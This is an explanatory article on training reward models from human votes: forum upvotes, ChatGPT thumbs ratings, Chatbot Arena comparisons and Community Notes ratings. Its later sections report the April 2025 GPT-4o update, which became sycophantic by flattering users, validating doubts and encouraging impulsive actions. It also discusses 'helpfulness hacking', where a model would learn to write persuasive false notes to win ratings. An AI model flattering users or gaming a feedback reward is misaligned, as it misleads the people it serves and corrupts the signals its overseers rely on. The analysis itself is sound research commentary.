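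The last phase used little data as well as small updates. Anthropic's 2021 PMP mixture had 8.3 million pairs, about 50 times the number of crowdworker comparisons. Small updates preserve what the network has already learned, which helps if voters and labelers mostly agree. If they consistently disagree about something, a short second phase with small updates will probably leave more of the voters' ranking in place.

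The paper doesn't isolate the effect of PMP on dialogue, so Anthropic's evidence for the extra stage still comes from its 2021 tests.

Bai and colleagues later measured the probability their models assigned to popular and unpopular answers on Stack Overflow. Assistants trained with RLHF separated the two more clearly than a language model fine-tuned on Python code did, although they had become worse at predicting the text itself. The crowdworkers' comparisons could have taught them this distinction, so the result doesn't show what PMP contributed or whether the voters' preferences survived.

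Anthropic also used votes in a second stage of training. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the assistant to behave as if it had read a set of example conversations. Half of the text for this stage came from Stack Exchange, with a question as the user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. An experiment without any votes would have to replace this text too.

The first Qwen assistants followed the same order. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, describe PMP on a "vast" set of comparisons, followed by fine-tuning on a more carefully labeled set. For the second set, they sorted user requests with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for variety and difficulty. Qwen models of several sizes wrote the responses, and annotators scored them under a standard guideline. The team published accuracies after each stage, in percent:

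| Test pairs | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own, responses from models without RLHF | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen's own, including responses from models with RLHF | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base batch | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online batch | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| SHP's Reddit votes | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Steps in mathematical solutions | 70.6 | 70.5 |

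Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Qwen's own pairs by 8 to 12 points and lowered it elsewhere by at most 2.5 points. This is encouraging for training in that order, because the second stage taught the new preferences without erasing much of what the model learned in the first. But the table includes no model that was fine-tuned without preference model pretraining (PMP), so it's unclear whether PMP was necessary.

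Qwen's PMP result may not be evidence about votes either. The report's account of PMP doesn't name the source of the comparisons, and two scores suggest that they didn't come only from forum votes. The model got only 60% on SHP, whereas a reward model that Meta trained partly on SHP reached 80%, according to *Llama 2* (2023). On Anthropic's base batch, Qwen's model got 76.5% before fine-tuning, while the formula from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gives only about 72% for their largest reward model after 80,000 helpfulness comparisons. The base batch may be easier than the pairs behind that formula, but Qwen's PMP data may also have included Anthropic's comparisons or something very similar. The Qwen team, however, presents the PMP results as evidence of generalization to unfamiliar data.

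### Votes and comparisons in one mixture

Meta had far more human comparisons than Anthropic. For *Llama 2*, annotators compared responses from Meta's own models 1,418,091 times. The researchers combined these with about 1.5 million public pairs, including 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. These two vote-based sources made up 38% of all the pairs and about three-quarters of the public ones.

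Meta trained two reward models on different data mixtures. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public sets. If the sampling was uniform, votes made up at most about 37% of that mixture. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, so votes made up at most 10% of its mixture.

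The researchers first used the public pairs to get the reward models working while Meta's annotators were still collecting comparisons. They kept the pairs afterwards because they saw no negative transfer, meaning the public data did not make the models worse at judging Meta's own responses. They also thought the added variety could help the models generalize and make them harder for an assistant to exploit.

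In discussing the mixture, the researchers give no scores for a model trained without the public data, so readers can't judge how large a loss they would have noticed. They found no harm from the public data, but that doesn't show that it helped. Because they discuss the public sets together, a small gain from Anthropic's comparisons could have hidden a small loss from Stack Exchange.

Meta's tests also included SteamSHP-XL, a model with about 3 billion parameters that Stanford had trained on SHP's votes and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Open Assistant's reward model, from an open-source project, served as another baseline. These are accuracies in percent:

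| Test pairs | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | Llama 2 helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 52.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 66.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 34.2 | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 54.7 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| SHP | 75.7 | 55.0 | 80.0 |

SteamSHP-XL did well on the kind of votes it had trained on but barely better than guessing on Meta's comparisons. It scored 34.2% on harmlessness, so it usually rated the more harmful response higher. Training on helpfulness comparisons probably caused this, since Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness. Reddit votes evidently didn't correct this. Llama 2's mixture included both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but its reward model also differed from SteamSHP-XL in size, starting point and amount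 of data.

Researchers still use SteamSHP. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training language models on four SHP boards (academia, baking, engineering and philosophy), with a smaller SteamSHP model as the judge. This judge can reasonably measure whether a model has learned what those boards upvote. But because it was trained on the same kind of votes, its scores are weak evidence of whether other people would find the answers helpful.

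AI labels soon made up a large share of such mixtures. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) was trained on 749,702 pairs. About 45% were labeled by an AI model, 28% came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's human comparisons, and 26% came from SHP votes.

### Why the order might matter

Votes and human comparisons are difficult to balance in a mixture when the comparisons are scarce. If Anthropic had shuffled its PMP data together with its dialogue comparisons, the comparisons would have been only about 2% of the mixture. The team could have repeated them many times, at the risk of overfitting, or thrown away most of the votes. Training in sequence avoids this choice because the network trains on all the votes first and the human comparisons last. Meta had 1.4 million comparisons, so it didn't face this problem.

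A sequence also takes less computation to update than a mixture. Meta collected new comparisons every week because reward models quickly lose accuracy when the assistant's responses change. A developer who saves the network after the vote stage can repeat only the short second stage for each new batch, whereas a developer who trains on a mixture has to go through the votes again.

Mixing has the advantage of keeping the votes in training to the end, so the network can't forget what it learned from them without its loss on them rising. This might have prevented some of the decline in WorldPM, where fine-tuning on human comparisons made the reward model worse at spotting planted errors.

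Mixing puts conflicting labels in the same training data. A large network may learn that people want different things from a forum answer and an assistant's reply, since the two look different. Anthropic's experiments with other mixtures support this. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest. Adding summary comparisons to the dialogue data also did not reduce accuracy on either task.

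A developer could combine sequencing and mixing by training on votes first, then on human comparisons with a small share of votes mixed in. Nobody appears to have compared this compromise with a sequence and a mixture on the same data in published work.

### Reward models without forum votes

The simplest alternative is to train only on a small, carefully labeled set such as HelpSteer2. Nvidia used annotations from that project to build a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Leaving out votes probably lowers accuracy, since a vote stage added 3.3 points to the average accuracy of the larger model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on HelpSteer2.

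Another option is to replace the votes with an even larger supply of public AI-written pairs. The first *Skywork-Reward* (2024) used 80,000 pairs. In one part of that set, a Llama model wrote the responses and the reward model ArmoRM scored them, so no person judged them. Its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million, more than WorldPM's 15 million. An AI model wrote the request, the responses or both in over 99% of the original pool, so pairs of human forum answers can make up at most 1% of it, or 400,000 pairs.

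The Skywork team used its human annotators mainly to steer AI judges. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. Annotators checked a varied set of pairs under written instructions for each kind of task.
2. AI judges labeled other pairs, after seeing similar examples that the annotators had checked.
3. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.
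4. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the next round. It retrieved fewer for pairs that the model got right, depending on the model's confidence.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human labeling. Labels that matched the predictions of the best reward model so far were kept, and the others went to the AI judges. A separate model, trained only on human-checked pairs, served as a second filter.

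Checking the pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, but accuracy kept rising as the team added checked pairs. In a smaller experiment, filtering by AI judges alone gained 0.1 points, and human filtering gained 2.3.

Forum votes may need less cleaning than AI judgments, since filtering Stack Exchange pairs made little difference to WorldPM. A possible reason is that AI judges repeat the same mistakes over millions of pairs, while voters' mistakes vary more. This is only a guess, because the two teams used different data and filters.

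Wang and colleagues kept disputed labels, while the Skywork team reversed labels that its filters rejected and added some of those pairs to the training data of an experimental version. That version's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a vote is harder to defend than reversing an AI judge's label, because the vote may accurately record what a reader liked.

A separate first stage doesn't have to use votes either, as POLAR and the method based on web pages show. But POLAR needs a reference response for everything it scores, which is easy to supply in training but harder for an open-ended request with no agreed answer.

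### Scores from different recipes rarely match

A developer might hope to settle the matter by comparing published benchmark scores. ArmoRM shows why this can mislead, because both Wang and colleagues and the Skywork team tested it:

| Test | ArmoRM in WorldPM's results | ArmoRM in Skywork's results |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes (PPE) | 60.2 | 60.6 |
| Checkable answers (PPE) | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| RMB | 72.3 | 64.6 |
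| RewardBench | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 69.2 |

The model is the same, so the gaps of 6 to 8 points on RM-Bench and RMB must come from how the teams ran the tests. Wang and colleagues say they did not strictly follow the benchmarks' procedures. Comparing WorldPM with Skywork on those two tests would therefore be meaningless.

The two teams' results are nearly comparable on PPE's human votes, which come from Chatbot Arena. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs scored 62.8% on these votes. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models scored 70.6% when they started from Qwen3 and 77.3% when they started from Llama 3.1. The Skywork models clearly predict Arena users' votes better. But changing the starting model alone made a 6.7-point difference, and the recipes also differ in how much data they use, how they check it, and how closely the training responses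 resemble those in the test.

Only a comparison that changes one thing at a time can show what the votes contribute. For the main choices, the evidence is as follows:

| Choice | Is there a controlled comparison? |
|---|---|
| Votes first or no votes | Yes, from Anthropic in 2021 and from Wang and colleagues |
| Votes in the mixture or no votes | *Llama 2* reports no harm, but gives no scores |
| Votes first or votes in the mixture | None of these recipes tests it |
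| Checked or unchecked AI-written pairs | Yes, in *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| A first stage without votes or no first stage | Yes, in the POLAR experiments |
| A first stage with or without votes | None of these recipes tests it at equal size |

### Cost, control and permission

In 2021, votes were attractive because few other sources could supply millions of comparisons. Skywork's 26 million pairs show that this is no longer true. Votes are still cheaper to label because the voters have already done the work, but training on them can be expensive, as with 15 million pairs and a 72-billion-parameter network. Developers can now avoid that expense by downloading the finished WorldPM model. The Skywork team limited its models to 8 billion parameters because larger ones cost too much to train and are less practical to use.

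Human comparisons give the developer more control than votes already cast, because the developer can tell annotators how to judge. Skywork's annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. To measure how much such rules helped, the team gave the same annotators three similar sets of response pairs. Their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what the user probably wanted, and by 3.2 points when they had the full rules and tools.

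The Skywork team acknowledges that exerting this control through detailed guidelines leaves less room for minority preferences. Voters follow their own standards, so their votes may reflect preferences that no guideline mentions.

Developers may be unable to use votes at all, because the right to reuse forum posts may be uncertain or revocable. AI-written pairs aren't subject to the forum's terms, but they have licenses too. The Skywork team used only public datasets that allowed redistribution, and it recorded the source and license of each.

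Automatic checks also weaken the case for votes, because they reduce the need for reward models on tasks with checkable answers, where votes helped most. Rules are now used to reward correct mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues also mention searching for evidence to help judge factual claims, and comparing responses with a reference answer where one exists. With HelpSteer2, the vote stage raised their larger model's accuracy by an average of 5.2 points on eight tests with checkable answers, but by only 1.2 points on three tests of opinion.

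For a team with a few thousand human comparisons and no program that can check its assistant's answers, training on votes first is still the best-supported way to use the votes, though the team should expect the smaller of those two gains. A team with hundreds of thousands of good comparisons has less reason to do this, because the larger model's average gain shrank to 0.3 points with the 800,000-pair RLHFlow mixture. Mixing makes most sense for a team that, like Meta, has enough comparisons of its own to keep the votes in the minority. Such a team can also train a second reward model without the votes and have people compare the resulting assistants.

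## What changes when people vote on answers written by AI?

Forum users vote mostly on answers by other people, which may be one reason Rosset's upvote-only model gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that judges liked. Votes on AI-written text avoid this mismatch. ChatGPT users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between two anonymous answers, and contributors to Community Notes on the social network X rate notes that AI models have drafted. In each case the votes can influence what the models write next, so a model can learn to exploit the voters' weaknesses.

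### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

A thumbs-up usually comes from the person who asked the question and applies to a single answer. A developer can't make a comparison pair from it directly, because nobody rejected a second answer to the same request. The developer can instead train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use the prediction as a reward. OpenAI has used a reward based on thumbs ratings, though its public accounts of the episode below don't explain how it calculated the reward.

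An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior.

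OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honest or sensible advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behavior did not meet its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

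OpenAI established that the model had become sycophantic and that its tests had missed this, but it only suspected the cause. Its early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

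OpenAI rolled back all the changes at once and did not report an experiment that removed them one at a time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, describes the weakening of the other rewards as a fact, though OpenAI was less definite.

The explanation is plausible because a new signal can change a model's behavior even if the old one still works. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.68. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the flattering answer leads by 0.12, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

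Several checks before the release did not stop the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new model to a small number of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

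The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training makes the model more flattering, and this then looks like an improvement in the test.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. It still considered thumbs feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if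 people enjoy agreement at first but regret acting on it later.

### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, write the requests themselves and can declare a tie between the two answers. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and gives each AI model a rating on an Elo-style scale. Voters see both answers but no earlier vote totals, so an answer can't win through a head start or herding, as it can on a forum. However, each label reflects one person's opinion, while a forum total can combine many.

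*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at around 3 million votes. The site has published some of them with the full conversations, including a set of 33,000 and a later one of about 100,000. Every vote except a tie is already a comparison pair, so a developer can train a reward model on these datasets with the usual loss, without first converting vote totals into labels. In the best-documented experiments, Frick and colleagues used the data to test reward models, and Singh and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models, so neither shows how good a reward model trained only on the votes would be.

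Voters choose the questions as well as the preferred answers, and software developers are overrepresented among them. One public set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of questions also changes over time. English fell from over 80% of requests in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so older votes would give a reward model fewer training examples in other languages.

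Length alone predicts these votes about as well as some reward models do. On the difficult requests in PPE, Frick and colleagues found that a simple baseline that relies on length matched the voter's choice 59.8% of the time. ArmoRM matched it 60.6% of the time, a 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia 59.3%, and Athene-70B, the most accurate reward model, 66.6%.

Length was much less useful for ranking the 20 AI models that had written the answers. The baseline's ranking had a correlation of 0.34 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.93 for Athene-70B's. Although voters often pick the longer answer, the AI models they prefer overall are not simply the ones that write the most.

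Voters don't have to explain their choices, so researchers have tried to infer the reasons. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 votes. It cited clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%, and gave more than one reason for most votes. When 50 people looked at samples of the pairs of answers and picked likely reasons from a list, they included GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time.

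This shows that other people find the suggestions believable, but not that the suggestions motivated the original voters. Someone who valued a thorough answer would cast the same vote as someone who was merely impressed by a long one.

### Who benefits from Arena votes?

A company that serves its own model to the site sees every request the model receives there. A company whose model is hosted by a third party often has to rely on public data or ask for 20% of its model's comparison data, including the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a combined 29.7%.

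The paper gives several reasons for the imbalance. The site showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company. Some companies also tested many unreleased versions, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models.

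LMArena disputes several of these points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts open models at 40.9% and objects to a figure of 8.8% that left out open-weight models. Much of that disagreement is about definitions, since Singh and colleagues separately estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. LMArena also says that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any company can test as many versions as the site has room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

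To see what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy went through 1,300 updates of 128 examples, with a different share of the examples taken from Arena comparisons. A GPT-4o judge then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 requests from Arena Hard, whose questions come from the site. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

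| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%, the figure Singh and colleagues emphasized. LMArena objected that Arena Hard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the site. This objection is sound, although Arena Hard scores have closely tracked the site's rankings.

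The experiment also doesn't measure how useful the votes are as a reward, because it used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to the Arena, but MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the copies may have become better at chat in general. A test on everyday requests from another source would show whether they had.

Votes can also influence a product when nobody trains on them. A company can test several versions of a model privately and release the one with the highest rating, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Some of the winner's lead will be luck. For N equally good versions, Singh and colleagues estimate the expected boost as:

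> boost = σ × √(2 × ln N)

Here σ is the typical random error in a rating, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 tested versions, the formula gives a boost of nearly 18 points, but it is an approximation that somewhat overestimates the boost. The exact average for the best of 50 random draws is about 14 points. LMArena estimates around 11 points and adds that the boost disappears as new votes arrive.

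The paper's larger figures of 50 to 100 points come from simulations in which the versions differ in quality. Much of that gain would come from choosing a version that voters prefer, rather than from an error in its rating. LMArena considers this kind of selection a benefit of the site.

Companies could keep the ratings of their discarded versions private, which hid how many versions they had tried before getting a high rating. The blogger Simon Willison criticized LMArena's first replies for not addressing this. In its longer response, LMArena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it planned to mark the model's rating as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

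### Community Notes and people who usually disagree

On X, Community Notes contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. Others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to everyone only if it wins support from people who have tended to disagree in the past. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

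> rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from the pattern of ratings. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint and serves as its helpfulness score.

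Suppose μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone, left-leaning users have a factor of −1 and right-leaning users have a factor of 1. These invented notes show how the score differs from an average:

| Note | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users | Average rating | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 users, all rate it 1 | 10 users, all rate it 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 50 users, average rating 0.8 | 50 users, average rating 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

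Note A has the higher average, but only because more left-leaning people rated it. The viewpoint factors account for all of its support, so its score is zero and note B wins. A count of net votes would favor A. (The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings.)

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed using this score to train AI writers. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note. The system would calculate the score, i_n, from these predictions and use it as the reward. They called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

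They also warned that it could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes with false claims. It could also make every note bland and inoffensive, to avoid annoying either side. To counter this, they suggested an extra reward for notes with a new style or approach.

### AI-written notes since 2025

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran an AI writer that combined web searches, drafting and quality checks (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically neutral users rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning users did nearly the same. Among right-leaning users, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01, so the AI notes' broader appeal came mostly from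 the left and center.

The AI notes still reached helpful status less often, 13% of the time compared with 18% for human notes. Timing was probably part of the reason. At that stage, AI writers could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and their notes received a median of 22 ratings compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

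The nearest thing to a trial of the 2025 training proposal is the Community Writer, a system that Community Notes staff at SpaceXAI built around the company's Grok models. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe several points at which past ratings influence its notes:

- A version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data writes up to three drafts, as does a standard Grok model.
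- A small model trained on earlier ratings and outcomes picks the best draft from each writer. This is best-of-N sampling with N up to 3.
- Another customized Grok model predicts whether people will find the note helpful and can reject it.
- After submission, a further model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so people and AI often covered different posts.

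These results show that ratings can guide a large AI writing system. They don't show how much the extra training helped, because the system also chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed and removes many failures, and the main results don't separate the specially trained writer from standard Grok. Miller and colleagues describe that training only in general terms and don't specify whether it used the reward that Li and colleagues proposed.

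Helpful ratings don't guarantee accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers. If the Community Writer had learned to write persuasive but false notes, its success figures could look just as good. Independently fact-checking a random sample of its notes would test for this.

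Ratings can also lead to changes without a reward model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines Collaborative Notes, in which contributors rate an AI-written note and can suggest revisions in their own words. Unlike a low rating, a written suggestion can identify the specific problem, such as a wrong date or a weak source.

### How these votes differ from forum votes and paid comparisons

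The sources differ in who judges, what they judge and why they take part. The reasons in the last column are the likely ones, since few voters explain their motives:

| Source | Who judges | What they judge | Why they take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Readers who choose to vote | Mostly human answers, often with earlier votes visible | An answer helped or entertained them |
| Thumbs | Users who choose to press a button | Usually one answer to their own request | They are pleased or annoyed |
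| Arena votes | Visitors to a site for testing AI models | Two anonymous answers to their own request | They are curious about the models |
| Community Notes ratings | Contributors who join the program | A note with sources about someone else's post | They want to influence what X shows |
| Paid comparisons | People whom the developer selects | Two responses, usually under written instructions | They are paid |

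Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes come from people who use the assistant, which makes them more relevant than forum votes, but users who don't press a button are missing from the data. The answers that receive votes may also be unusual, because an ordinary reply gives people little reason to react. A developer who pays for comparisons can choose the judges and the requests, and can make sure the data includes routine questions.

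Voters' attention matters most when an answer is persuasive but wrong. A user who believes a false answer may give it a thumbs-up immediately and discover the problem days later. Forum answers stay public for years, so later readers can try them before voting. A developer can require paid judges to check facts, as the Skywork team did, but an Arena voter can choose a winner without checking anything. Community Notes raters can check a note's sources, but the rating formula doesn't measure whether they did.

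Paid judges may hurry to finish, as Askell and colleagues suspected their contractors did. Volunteers don't have that reason to rush, but companies have a commercial interest in how they vote. Singh and colleagues cite studies showing that people can manipulate Arena rankings with little effort by identifying which answer a particular model wrote and voting for it.

People can also vote on an AI assistant's new answers as it changes, while most forum votes are on text the assistant did not write. But if the votes are used in training, the next version may win more votes by exploiting voters' mistakes. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree removes some one-sided preferences, but it would not remove a preference for flattery that both sides share.
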